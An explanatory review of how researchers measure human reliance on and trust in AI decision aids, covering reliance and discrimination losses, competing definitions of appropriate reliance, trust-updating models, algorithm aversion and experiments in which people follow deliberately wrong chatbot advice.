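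The contradiction arises because the usual definition judges each decision by how it turned out. If this person had no way of recognising the 10 wrong answers, accepting them was part of the best available policy. Guo and colleagues instead ask how well she could have done with the information she had. They define her reliance level as the probability that she follows the aid when its answer differs from her own, which is 0.72 for both bank analysts. They then compare four scores:

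- The baseline, R₀, is the expected score from the better of two fixed policies: always following the aid, or always keeping one's own answer.
- The benchmark, R, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and each time chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff.
- The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is the expected score of the same ideal decision-maker if she has to follow the aid exactly as often as the real person does.
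- The actual score, S, is what the real person achieves.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by combining the person's answers with the aid's. Guo and colleagues express two kinds of loss as fractions of it:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − S) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. For the bank analysts with equal costs, always following the program gives 60 right answers, so R₀ is 60. Suppose the ideal analyst can always tell who is right, so R is 100. If she had to switch 72 times, she would accept all 60 right corrections and 12 wrong ones, so Rₘ is 88.

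Both analysts then have a reliance loss of 12/40, or 0.30. B's discrimination loss is zero, since she already does as well as anyone could with 72 switches. A's is 24/40, or 0.60. B only needs to follow the program less often, if she drops the right cases. Telling A to do the same would harm her results. If she cut her switches from 72 to 60 without choosing them any better, she would accept about 40 right corrections and 20 wrong ones, and her right answers would fall from 64 to 60.

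The same 12 surplus switches can matter far more when costs are unequal. If a fraud costs 10 and a blocked payment costs 1, the baseline is to ignore the program and lose 60. B loses 120, all of it from following the program too often, so her reliance loss rises from 0.30 to 2.0. Anyone with a total above 1 would do better with a fixed policy.

### How good could anyone be?

A benchmark of 100 assumes that the information on the screen always shows who is right, but it seldom does. Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds for the benchmark. For the upper bound, they treat every case as unique, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows each answer. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and let the decision-maker use only each group's average results.

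Suppose that 60 of the 100 disputed payments are domestic, and the program is right about 51 of them. The other 40 are foreign, and it is right about 9. An ideal analyst who knew only this would follow the program on every domestic payment and overrule it on every foreign one, getting 51 + 31 = 82 right. Against that benchmark, A's discrimination loss falls from 0.60 to about 0.52. B gets 88 right, above the benchmark, so she must be noticing something besides the destination. A benchmark may be low because the groups are crude, rather than because people can't distinguish the cases any better.

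The kind of error an aid makes determines whether anyone can outperform it. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which don't. If all of an aid's errors are random and it is better than the person on average, she should always follow it. Her relative self-reliance is then zero, the worst possible value, even though she is doing the right thing. In Guo and colleagues' framework, the benchmark equals the baseline here, so there is nothing to gain from combining the person's judgment with the aid's, and both losses are undefined.

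The costs of errors can also remove the gain. If a fraud costs ten times as much as a blocked payment, the ideal analyst should accept the answer "genuine" only when it is more than 91% likely to be right. The program classifies 85% of domestic payments correctly and a smaller share of foreign ones, so an analyst who knew only the destination should never follow it. The best reliance level drops from 60% to zero, although the program's accuracy has not changed.

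Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments with this framework. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, and people did worse than the AI alone however it presented its advice. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether people and an AI together can outperform either alone. Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heat map of the words behind its answer. This is surprising, because the accuracy figure was the same for every review. Perhaps participants compared it with their own confidence, which varied between reviews.

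Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI than either did alone, but Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation probably overstates how much people could improve, because it used the upper-bound benchmark, which no real person could reach. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions also held with grouped cases.

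In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's advice at once, while others answered before seeing it and then answered again. Those who answered first had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the reliance that the researcher wants to measure. If a bank asks its analysts for a first answer in a test but shows them the program's answer immediately in daily work, the test may overstate their ability to judge how often to follow the program.

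Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has limits. It assumes that a person chooses between her own answer and the aid's, but someone estimating a price can settle on a figure between the two. Discrimination loss can also come from misjudging when the aid is right or from misjudging when one is right oneself, and the framework doesn't separate these two mistakes.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

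Researchers have not agreed on which cases to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. They found three views. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final answer. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 and which asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the person. The views give different names to the same eight outcomes:

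| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
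| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The choice of view can change a result considerably. Over all 300 payments, the program was wrong 60 times, in 40 of the disagreements and 20 of the agreements. On the traditional view, B accepted wrong advice in 32 of the 60 cases, or 53%. On the appropriateness view, she accepted it in 12 of 40, or 30%, because the 20 shared errors don't count. Both figures are correct, and a bank could use the 53% to judge how many of the program's errors get past its analysts and the 30% to judge how often the program leads an analyst away from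 a right answer.

The dominance view usefully separates all eight outcomes, but its names are confusing. Its term for switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "beneficial over-reliance", although an aid is meant to produce such corrections. An assessor can avoid the argument over names by publishing the eight counts, from which anyone can calculate the measures used by all three views.

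Even the appropriateness view leaves out some disagreements when there are more than two possible answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which used the two relative rates, participants chose among a common cold, influenza and dengue. If a participant chooses cold, the AI predicts influenza and the patient has dengue, the participant and the AI disagree and are both wrong. Neither rate includes that case, whatever the participant decides next.

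Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. People may rate a system highly because it agrees with them. The review does not test this by comparing trust scores with behaviour across the 22 studies, so the conclusion rests mostly on what the ratings measure. It is still convincing, because a single score for the whole aid can't show in which cases a person follows it. A and B could easily give the program the same score.

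In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system followed its recommendations more often (correlation 0.425). But their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it, and following it often isn't the same as following it when it is right. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that is harder to reconcile with using trust scores as a warning sign. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%.

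The 22 studies are also a narrow basis for judging how experts rely on AI at work. Twenty used lay participants, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Twenty had participants answer before seeing the advice in at least part of the study, so most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes from people who had already given their own answer.

### When nobody knows the right answer

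In an experiment the researcher knows which advice was right, but at work she often doesn't. She then can't calculate accuracy, over-reliance, under-reliance or the two relative rates, or use Guo and colleagues' framework to find the best reliance level and the two losses. She can still calculate agreement, switching and the reliance level, but A and B would score the same on all three. She can also measure trust, but a trust score describes only the person's attitude.

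Often the correct answer becomes known for only some cases. When an analyst accepts the program's view that a disputed payment is genuine, the payment goes through, and the customer will probably complain if it was a fraud. The bank would eventually find that 24 of the 72 payments A let through were fraudulent, compared with 12 of B's 72, but it would learn nothing about the 28 payments each analyst blocked. All of B's 28 were frauds but 12 of A's were honest, and without that information the bank can't work out either relative rate. It could phone the customers behind a random sample of the blocked payments. Investigating only the suspicious-looking ones would not work, because analysts are most likely to have judged those correctly.

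Assessors sometimes ask a panel of experts to supply the missing answers, but experts make mistakes too. Suppose the panel misjudges 10% of the disputed payments, regardless of the type of payment or what the analyst did. B's relative AI reliance would appear to be 0.95 instead of 1.00, and her relative self-reliance 0.60 instead of 0.70. A's rates would fall only slightly, to 0.79 and 0.37, so the difference between a good user and a poor one would look smaller than it is. If the panel members had seen the program's answers, they might also repeat its errors, and analysts who followed wrong advice would then appear to be right.

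*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions have no single correct answer to discover, and studies how people choose between AI advisers whose decisions and values match their own in different ways. Someone who prefers the adviser that shares her values isn't making an error in the way that an analyst who fails to catch a fraud is. Raees and Papangelis note a similar problem with AI systems that write text. Existing measures assume that there is a fixed right answer and that people either accept or reject the AI's output, but a person can accept half of a draft letter and rewrite the rest.

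One response is to ask people whether they would rely on the aid. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), participants used a dashboard or an AI chat system for industrial tasks and then said how willing they would be to rely on it for later decisions. This is a reasonable way to find out which system people prefer, but it has the same weakness as a trust score, since people may be equally willing to rely on a good system and a bad one. When part of the advice is factual, an assessor can do better by testing that part separately. If an AI system recommends that someone accept a job abroad, nobody can mark the recommendation right or wrong, but the assessor can insert a false salary or tax figure and see whether people notice it.

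## Following trust through repeated use and errors

People who use an aid every day keep learning about it, so a trust score describes only the moment when they gave it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, point out that most researchers have measured trust once, at the end of an experiment, and that trust may be rising in one person and falling in another with the same score. For example, one doctor's trust may be rising after a month of correct scan reports, while her colleague's is falling because he has just learned that the aid missed a bleed.

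Two such doctors can differ through luck alone. The scan program misses 5 bleeds per 1,000 patients it clears. If it clears 200 patients a year for each doctor, about 37% of doctors will have no missed bleed among their patients that year. An assessor who surveyed all the doctors once would find different levels of trust in the same program, and might wrongly attribute the differences to age or temperament.

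### How quickly people learn

In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017) followed this learning one case at a time. Their 21 participants, mostly students, played quality inspectors in a factory that made drinking glasses. A light came on when an aid classified a glass as faulty. Participants couldn't see the glass, so they had only the light to go on when deciding whether to pass the glass or examine it. They then learned whether the glass was faulty and rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 7. Each participant inspected 30 glasses with each of four aids, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

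Yu and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 (their lowest) to 1 (their highest). Trust in the three imperfect aids started at about 0.6 and settled after 20 to 26 glasses. By then, the correlation between average trust and accuracy was 0.9996, though it was based on only four averages. People could evidently tell the aids apart, but the rescaled ratings don't show whether they trusted any of them too much.

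Yu and colleagues advise measuring trust only after it has settled. This is good advice for predicting long-run trust, but an assessor also needs early ratings, because new users' trust can be badly wrong while they are already making real decisions. Trust can also settle too soon, since an aid that gives 20 correct answers in a row may still be wrong about one time in seven.

Participants' reliance was less sensible than their trust. As they lost trust in the aid that was right 70% of the time, they went against its advice more often, although they had no other information. A person who always follows such an aid is right 70% of the time, but one who follows it in a random 70% of cases and does the opposite in the rest is right only 58% of the time.

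### Muir's work on trust in machines

Muir was the first to propose that trust in machines develops much as trust between people does. She borrowed three stages from research on long-term relationships. In her account, users first judge whether the machine's actions are predictable, then whether the machine is dependable, and finally come to have faith that it will handle situations they have not yet seen.

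In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) studied trust using a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could run a pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. Operators used automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other function, but not to other components.

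The three stages came in an unexpected order, with faith predicting trust best at first, then dependability, then predictability. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan. She excluded three of them because they let the milk vat run empty. In her experiment, dependability predicted trust best throughout, as it did at most points in a later experiment with engineering students.

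Neither order is well established. Lee's first analysis had nine people, whose answers to the different questions were closely related. The dependability question, how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", is almost the same as asking how far they trusted it. An assessor can safely ignore the stages. The finding that small, harmless faults reduce trust is more useful, but it applies only when people notice the faults. Some of Lee's students did not, and those who knew something was wrong couldn't tell whether the pump or the display was faulty.

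### Trust compared with self-confidence

In 1992, Lee and Moray used a similar plant to study how trust changes from trial to trial. According to Yang and colleagues, participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each by hand or automatically, for 60 trials over three days. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Participants rated their trust after every trial. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each failure.

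Trust alone did not explain when people switched to manual control. Lee and Moray proposed that operators compare their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand. For example, suppose a junior doctor and a radiologist both rate their trust in the scan program at 0.7. If the junior doctor's confidence in her own reading is 0.5 and the radiologist's is 0.9, the junior doctor will tend to rely on the program and the radiologist will not. If a missed bleed then lowers both people's trust to 0.45, only the junior doctor changes her behaviour. An assessor who looked only at behaviour would wrongly conclude that the miss had affected only her.

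In John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a statistical model accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The model was based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control. The fit is close, but because the bias was estimated separately for each operator, the figures don't show how well the model would predict a new operator's behaviour.

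Self-confidence may also help explain why the Japanese students left the pump on automatic 64% of the time, compared with 12% for Muir and Moray's operators. Jieun Lee suggests that her students found manual control difficult and doubted they could do it well. She also suggests that people had become more used to automation since the 1980s, but her experiment can't separate the two explanations.

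### A simple updating model

A short formula captures much of this behaviour. Let T be a person's trust on a scale from 0 to 1, and let x be 1 if the aid turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong. After each case, trust moves a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

new T = T + w(x − T)

Suppose w is 0.1 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. One failure lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.56. The next success raises it by a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, to about 0.60, and each further success adds a little less. Trust is 0.79 after seven successes and passes 0.80 only after the eighth.

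The formula also gives the level around which trust settles. If the aid is right with probability r, the average rise from successes equals the average fall from failures when

T = 0.1r / (0.1r + 0.3(1 − r))

For aids that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, this gives T values of 0.75, 0.57 and 0.44. A person who starts at 0.6 should gain trust in the first aid, stay about level with the second and lose trust in the third. Yu and colleagues' participants did roughly this, though their trust in the 80% aid rose somewhat. The weights are illustrative, but T settles below r whenever failures count for more than successes. If T represents the reliability a person expects, they will underestimate the aid however long they use it.

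The model fits other results less well. In the model, each failure in a row lowers trust by less than the one before, because there is less trust left to lose. Yu and colleagues found that one failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three by 0.58, so the third lowered it the most. But runs of three were rare and came mostly from the least accurate aid, so this comparison is shaky.

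Unlike people, the model also treats all failures alike. Yang and colleagues showed 75 people 150 pictures and then asked them in 40 trials which of two images they had seen before. In each trial, participants chose an image, saw an aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether they were right and then rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

A wrong recommendation lowered trust more if the participant's final answer was also wrong. A correct one raised trust more if the participant had been wrong on their own. In the hospital, a doctor would lose less trust in the program if the radiologist caught a missed bleed in time than if the missed bleed put the patient in intensive care, although the program made the same mistake both times. But the researchers didn't control who followed the wrong advice. Participants who followed it probably already trusted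 the aid more, so they had more trust to lose, which could account for part of the difference.

### What published models add

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review several models of this kind. In Gao and Lee's (2006) model, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards what a person currently believes about the automation's capability. Self-confidence moves in the same way towards what the person believes about their own capability. The difference between trust and self-confidence gives the person's preference for automatic control. The model reproduces how trust tends to lag behind events, but Gao and Lee acknowledged that they had tested it on too little data.

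Lee and Moray's model predicts trust from four things: trust on the previous trial, the plant's performance, whether a fault occurred, and random variation. It uses performance and faults from both the current and previous trials. A single fault can therefore keep lowering trust after the pump has recovered, which matches John Lee's finding that the effects of faults spread over several trials.

Guo and Yang's model predicts trust from a user's accumulated experience with an aid. Predicted trust is a/(a + b), where a is the running total of evidence in the aid's favour and b is the running total of evidence against it. Suppose that a success adds 1 to a and a failure adds 3 to b. A new user with totals of 8 and 2 and a long-standing user with totals of 80 and 20 both have a trust of 0.80. One failure lowers the new user's trust to 0.62 but the long-standing user's only to 0.78. This fits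 Yu and colleagues' finding that failures lowered trust less as people gained experience with an aid.

Yet both users need exactly 12 successes to get back to 0.80. The long-standing user has less trust to regain, but each success also raises her trust by less. An assessor who sees trust dip only slightly after an error shouldn't assume that it will recover quickly.

Experience with an aid becomes a disadvantage if the aid gets worse. Suppose a software update makes it wrong in 4 of the next 10 cases. The new user's trust falls to 0.50, while the long-standing user's is still 0.73. This matters for current AI systems because their makers may replace the underlying model while users keep the same screen and habits.

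Guo and Yang's model predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's or Xu and Dudek's, the last of which infers trust partly from how often a person steps in to correct a robot. That result comes from one dataset, in which each participant had 100 interactions in a short time and immediately learned whether the automation had succeeded. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also note that several of the models leave out risk. Such models can describe how trust changes, but they can't predict that people will check more when an error would have worse consequences.

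The models don't match some of the evidence on recovery. In every model that keeps updating towards success, enough good performance restores trust completely. Jieun Lee reports that trust did not return to its former level in Lee and Moray's experiment, but she also cites studies in which it did. One is *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019), in which drivers' trust in an automated car kept growing except for a brief dip after the car asked them to take over. Drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study also regained their trust soon after their car stopped swerving. The kind of fault may explain the difference. A driver who is asked to take over learns that the car can detect its limits, whereas a pump that fails silently may do so again at any time.

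### Rejecting an aid after seeing it err

It is reasonable to trust a system less after it makes an error, but people sometimes then choose a worse alternative. In the five studies in *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether a statistical model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The tasks included predicting how well business students would do. Before choosing, participants saw the model, a human, both or neither make forecasts.

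Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

Other experiments show that people don't dislike algorithms in general. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. The effect was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did. Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Watch Me Improve*, found no difference in reliance between human and algorithmic advisers until participants had seen the advisers err. These results suggest that visible errors affect reliance more than the label "algorithm" does.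 The original studies also forced an all-or-nothing choice, whereas a doctor can accept a program's advice on one scan and question it on the next.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offered a different explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which covers nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that people become less sensitive to each additional unit of error, so an increase in error from 0 to 10 bothers them much more than an increase from 10 to 20. People therefore favour whichever method seems more likely to give a nearly perfect answer, even if its average error is larger.

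Suppose that a shop's forecasting program is always off by 10 units, while its manager is exactly right half the time and off by 24 the other half. The manager's average error is 12, so the program is more accurate on average. But if a person's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, her displeasure is √10, or about 3.2, with the program and averages only 2.4 with the manager, so she will prefer the manager. If demand is easy to predict and the program is off by only 1, her displeasure with it falls to 1.0, and she will prefer the program. People are therefore most likely to reject a good algorithm when outcomes are very uncertain, because even the best algorithm then seldom gets close.

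This preference for the riskier method can be reasonable, because a larger error doesn't always do more harm. Someone who misses the last train by 24 minutes is no worse off than someone who misses it by 10. But if every unsold unit costs the shop the same amount, the manager's forecasts are worse. An assessor should find out how the loss grows with the size of the error before calling the choice irrational.

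### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

A common explanation for algorithm aversion is that people expect automation to be almost perfect, so an error by a machine surprises them more than an error by a person. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. Jieun Lee cites work by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which people who expected perfection stopped using automation that fell short of it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's finding that people lose confidence faster in algorithms than in humans after seeing them make mistakes also fits this explanation.

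*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) examined how trust changes when decision support contains errors, using a simulated X-ray task. Participants received support that they believed came from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI system next and the novice least. Trust fell and recovered in all three groups, and participants were no less forgiving of the AI system than of the humans.

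In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Langer and colleagues (2023) had participants review shortlists of job applicants that came from either a person or an automated system. In four of the twelve rounds, the shortlists were mostly male, and participants then received an excuse. They trusted the automated system less from the start, but the biased shortlists lowered their trust in it less than their trust in the person. The excuse also restored less trust in the system. The smaller drop in trust is the opposite of what should happen if people expect perfection from machines. However, participants may not hold a machine responsible for unfairness as they would a person, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to ordinary errors of fact.

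How far trust falls depends partly on where it starts. In the simple model, one failure lowers one person's trust from 0.90 to 0.63 and another person's from 0.60 to 0.42. Both lose 30% of their trust, but the first drop is 0.27 and the second is 0.18. If trust in machines drops more in one study than in another, the difference could therefore reflect different starting levels. Researchers who want to show that people judge machines more harshly should compare proportional losses, or match the groups on trust before the error.

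The present evidence doesn't justify assuming that users expect perfection. An assessor can ask them, before they start, how many errors they expect in 100 cases. Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation doesn't require users to expect perfection, since a person may know that an algorithm will be off by 10 and still prefer a manager who is sometimes exactly right.

### What to record

An assessor who measures trust should also record when the aid's errors occurred. In the simple model, a person whose trust starts at 0.80 ends at 0.95 if one failure comes before 20 successes, but at 0.68 if it comes after them. The aid has the same record in both cases, but a questionnaire at the end would make it look like two different aids. Short ratings before and after a known error are much more informative than a single long questionnaire.

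She should also record which errors users could see. If an aid is right 90% of the time but users miss half of its errors and count those cases as successes, it seems to them to be right 95% of the time. In the simple model, their trust then settles at 0.86 instead of 0.75. A false alarm is usually obvious within minutes, while a missed bleed may be found days later at another hospital. So people may trust an aid that misses things more than one that gives false alarms, even if the misses do more harm.

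Participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment saw the true state of every glass, but users who can't see errors have to judge by other signs. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of AI chat models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

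The third thing to record is whether the outcome becomes known, and to whom. The doctor who discharged a patient may never hear that the patient came back, though the hospital's records show it. What users do also affects what they can learn. A person who frequently checks the aid's advice finds more of its errors, so her trust may fall below that of a colleague who never checks. Someone who stops using the aid after a bad error sees none of its later successes, so her trust has no chance to recover. The experiments don't reveal this problem, because participants saw the aid's advice in every trial whether or not they followed it. At work, the assessor can log what the aid would have advised when people ignored it, and compare that advice with the outcomes that later become known.

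## Finding where people follow wrong advice

Many of a decision aid's errors go unnoticed at work, so nobody knows how often people act on them. Researchers can measure this in experiments by deliberately giving people wrong advice. These experiments show that advice can remove a person's uncertainty without making her more likely to be right.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model almost always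 answered wrongly.

In the first experiment, participants could send each question to the live model, which failed to reply to about 10% of requests. From the second experiment on, participants saw wrong answers the model had given earlier. The last three experiments also varied the stakes. Half of the participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

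The table gives the share of questions that participants declined and, for the last three experiments, the share they got right.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
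| Fourth (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment with no money at stake, people without AI got 28 of every 100 questions right, declined to answer 32 and got 40 wrong. People with AI got 11 right, declined 2 and got 87 wrong. On balance, 30 of the 47 extra wrong answers replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer. The usual measures of over-reliance would miss the 30 because they rest on the assumption that everybody gives an answer.

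The third experiment also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, those without AI averaged 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right. They seem to have had a fair idea of how little they knew, although a confidence rating isn't a probability. Those with AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. People who declined a question probably gave low ratings, which would lower the average for the group without AI. But even if they had all answered 0, the rest of that group would have averaged only about 36.

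Money made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions in the third experiment, compared with 5.4 without money, and on 4.5 compared with 5.3 in the fourth. They also got more questions right when AI was available, and in the last two experiments they declined more often. Marcoccia and colleagues expected access to AI to weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

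Still, putting money at stake had much less effect than giving people AI. In the third experiment, people with AI and money at stake got 17% of questions right and 81% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 38 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

### Were they unreasonable to follow it?

Participants had to decide with what they knew, so following the chatbot's advice could have been sensible even though it was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the advice was wrong too often for this to be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, which is true of the result but not necessarily of the decision. Under these payments, answering is better than declining whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who has found chatbots right about three times in four would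 expect to gain 5 cents by copying the answer. That belief may be reasonable, since GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the researchers also tried, all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

Participants seem to have judged the AI by its average reliability, even on a kind of question where it was far less reliable. A doctor makes the same mistake if she trusts the scan program as much for patients over eighty, for whom it is less accurate, as for younger ones. This is a problem with chatbots because they answer almost any question fluently, so users get little warning when they reach a subject on which the answers are poor. But the experiments don't show that people would follow advice they had reason to doubt.

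The experiments also don't estimate how often AI is wrong in ordinary use, or how accurate people are when they use it. The researchers chose the questions to produce errors and say that measuring AI's accuracy was not their aim. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right, in which case doing so would mostly be an improvement. All five experiments also used the same six questions.

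IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed. In the article, Capraro contrasts these results with research on human advisers, where people usually move only part of the way towards the advice. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone estimating a price can move a third of the way towards her adviser's figure, but someone naming the colour of a turtle has to choose one answer or the other.

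### Following right and wrong advice from the same chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people both right and wrong advice to compare the two. In their first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

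The study had 121 participants work alone and let 238 consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it in just over half of the trials. When they did, they followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender".

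The 79.8% figure overstates how much harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answer was the one people were already tempted to give, and participants who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. A participant who would have answered 10 cents anyway counts as following the chatbot if it gave that answer too.

Accuracy is a better guide to the effect of wrong advice than how often people follow it. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, including the trials in which they didn't consult it. Wrong advice therefore reduced the number of right answers by about 14 per 100 trials. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, that is about 27 per 100 consultations, or a third of the 80 in which people followed its wrong answer. They would probably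 have got the other 53 wrong without help.

People with the chatbot did slightly better overall, although it was wrong about half the time. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of about 51%, compared with 46% for people on their own. Correct advice helped more than wrong advice hurt, so a chatbot would lower accuracy on these puzzles only if it were right less than about 36% of the time. An assessor shouldn't apply that threshold to other tasks, because wrong advice could have lowered accuracy more if it hadn't matched people's own mistakes.

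Confidence rose faster than accuracy. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. The chatbot group's confidence did not fall detectably as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. Like Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, people in the first experiment had no indication of which answers were wrong. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and gave feedback after each puzzle, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy.

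Participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong advice. Those who did better on a short intelligence test followed less of it. Shaw and Nave measured trust with three items based on the Jian scale. They did this after the puzzles, so some people may have rated AI highly because they believed it had just helped them.

### What people take for signs of reliability

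People who can't see how reliable an aid is have to judge it by something else. As described in the previous section, longer explanations made people more confident in a chatbot's answers. Speed may have a similar effect.

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) describes seven experiments with 506 participants in all. Participants watched people and AI systems make visual choices and reported how confident each seemed. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, participants judged an agent more confident when it answered quickly or when the choice seemed easy for it, even if this wasn't justified. In another paper by Colombatto and Fleming, people judged AI more confident than humans although the two behaved identically. The difference was smaller for more subjective decisions, such as naming an emotion,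 and depended on what people already believed about the agents' abilities.

How quickly a person reaches a judgement is often a useful sign of how hard it was. If a radiologist clears one scan in five seconds and studies another for five minutes, the doctor can infer that the second was probably harder. But if a program takes three seconds over every scan, the doctor can't use its speed to tell which ones were easy. People can also be misled by how easy a question seems to them. Anyone who has just watched *Momo* can name the colour of the turtle, but the question is hard for a model that has learned mostly from text.

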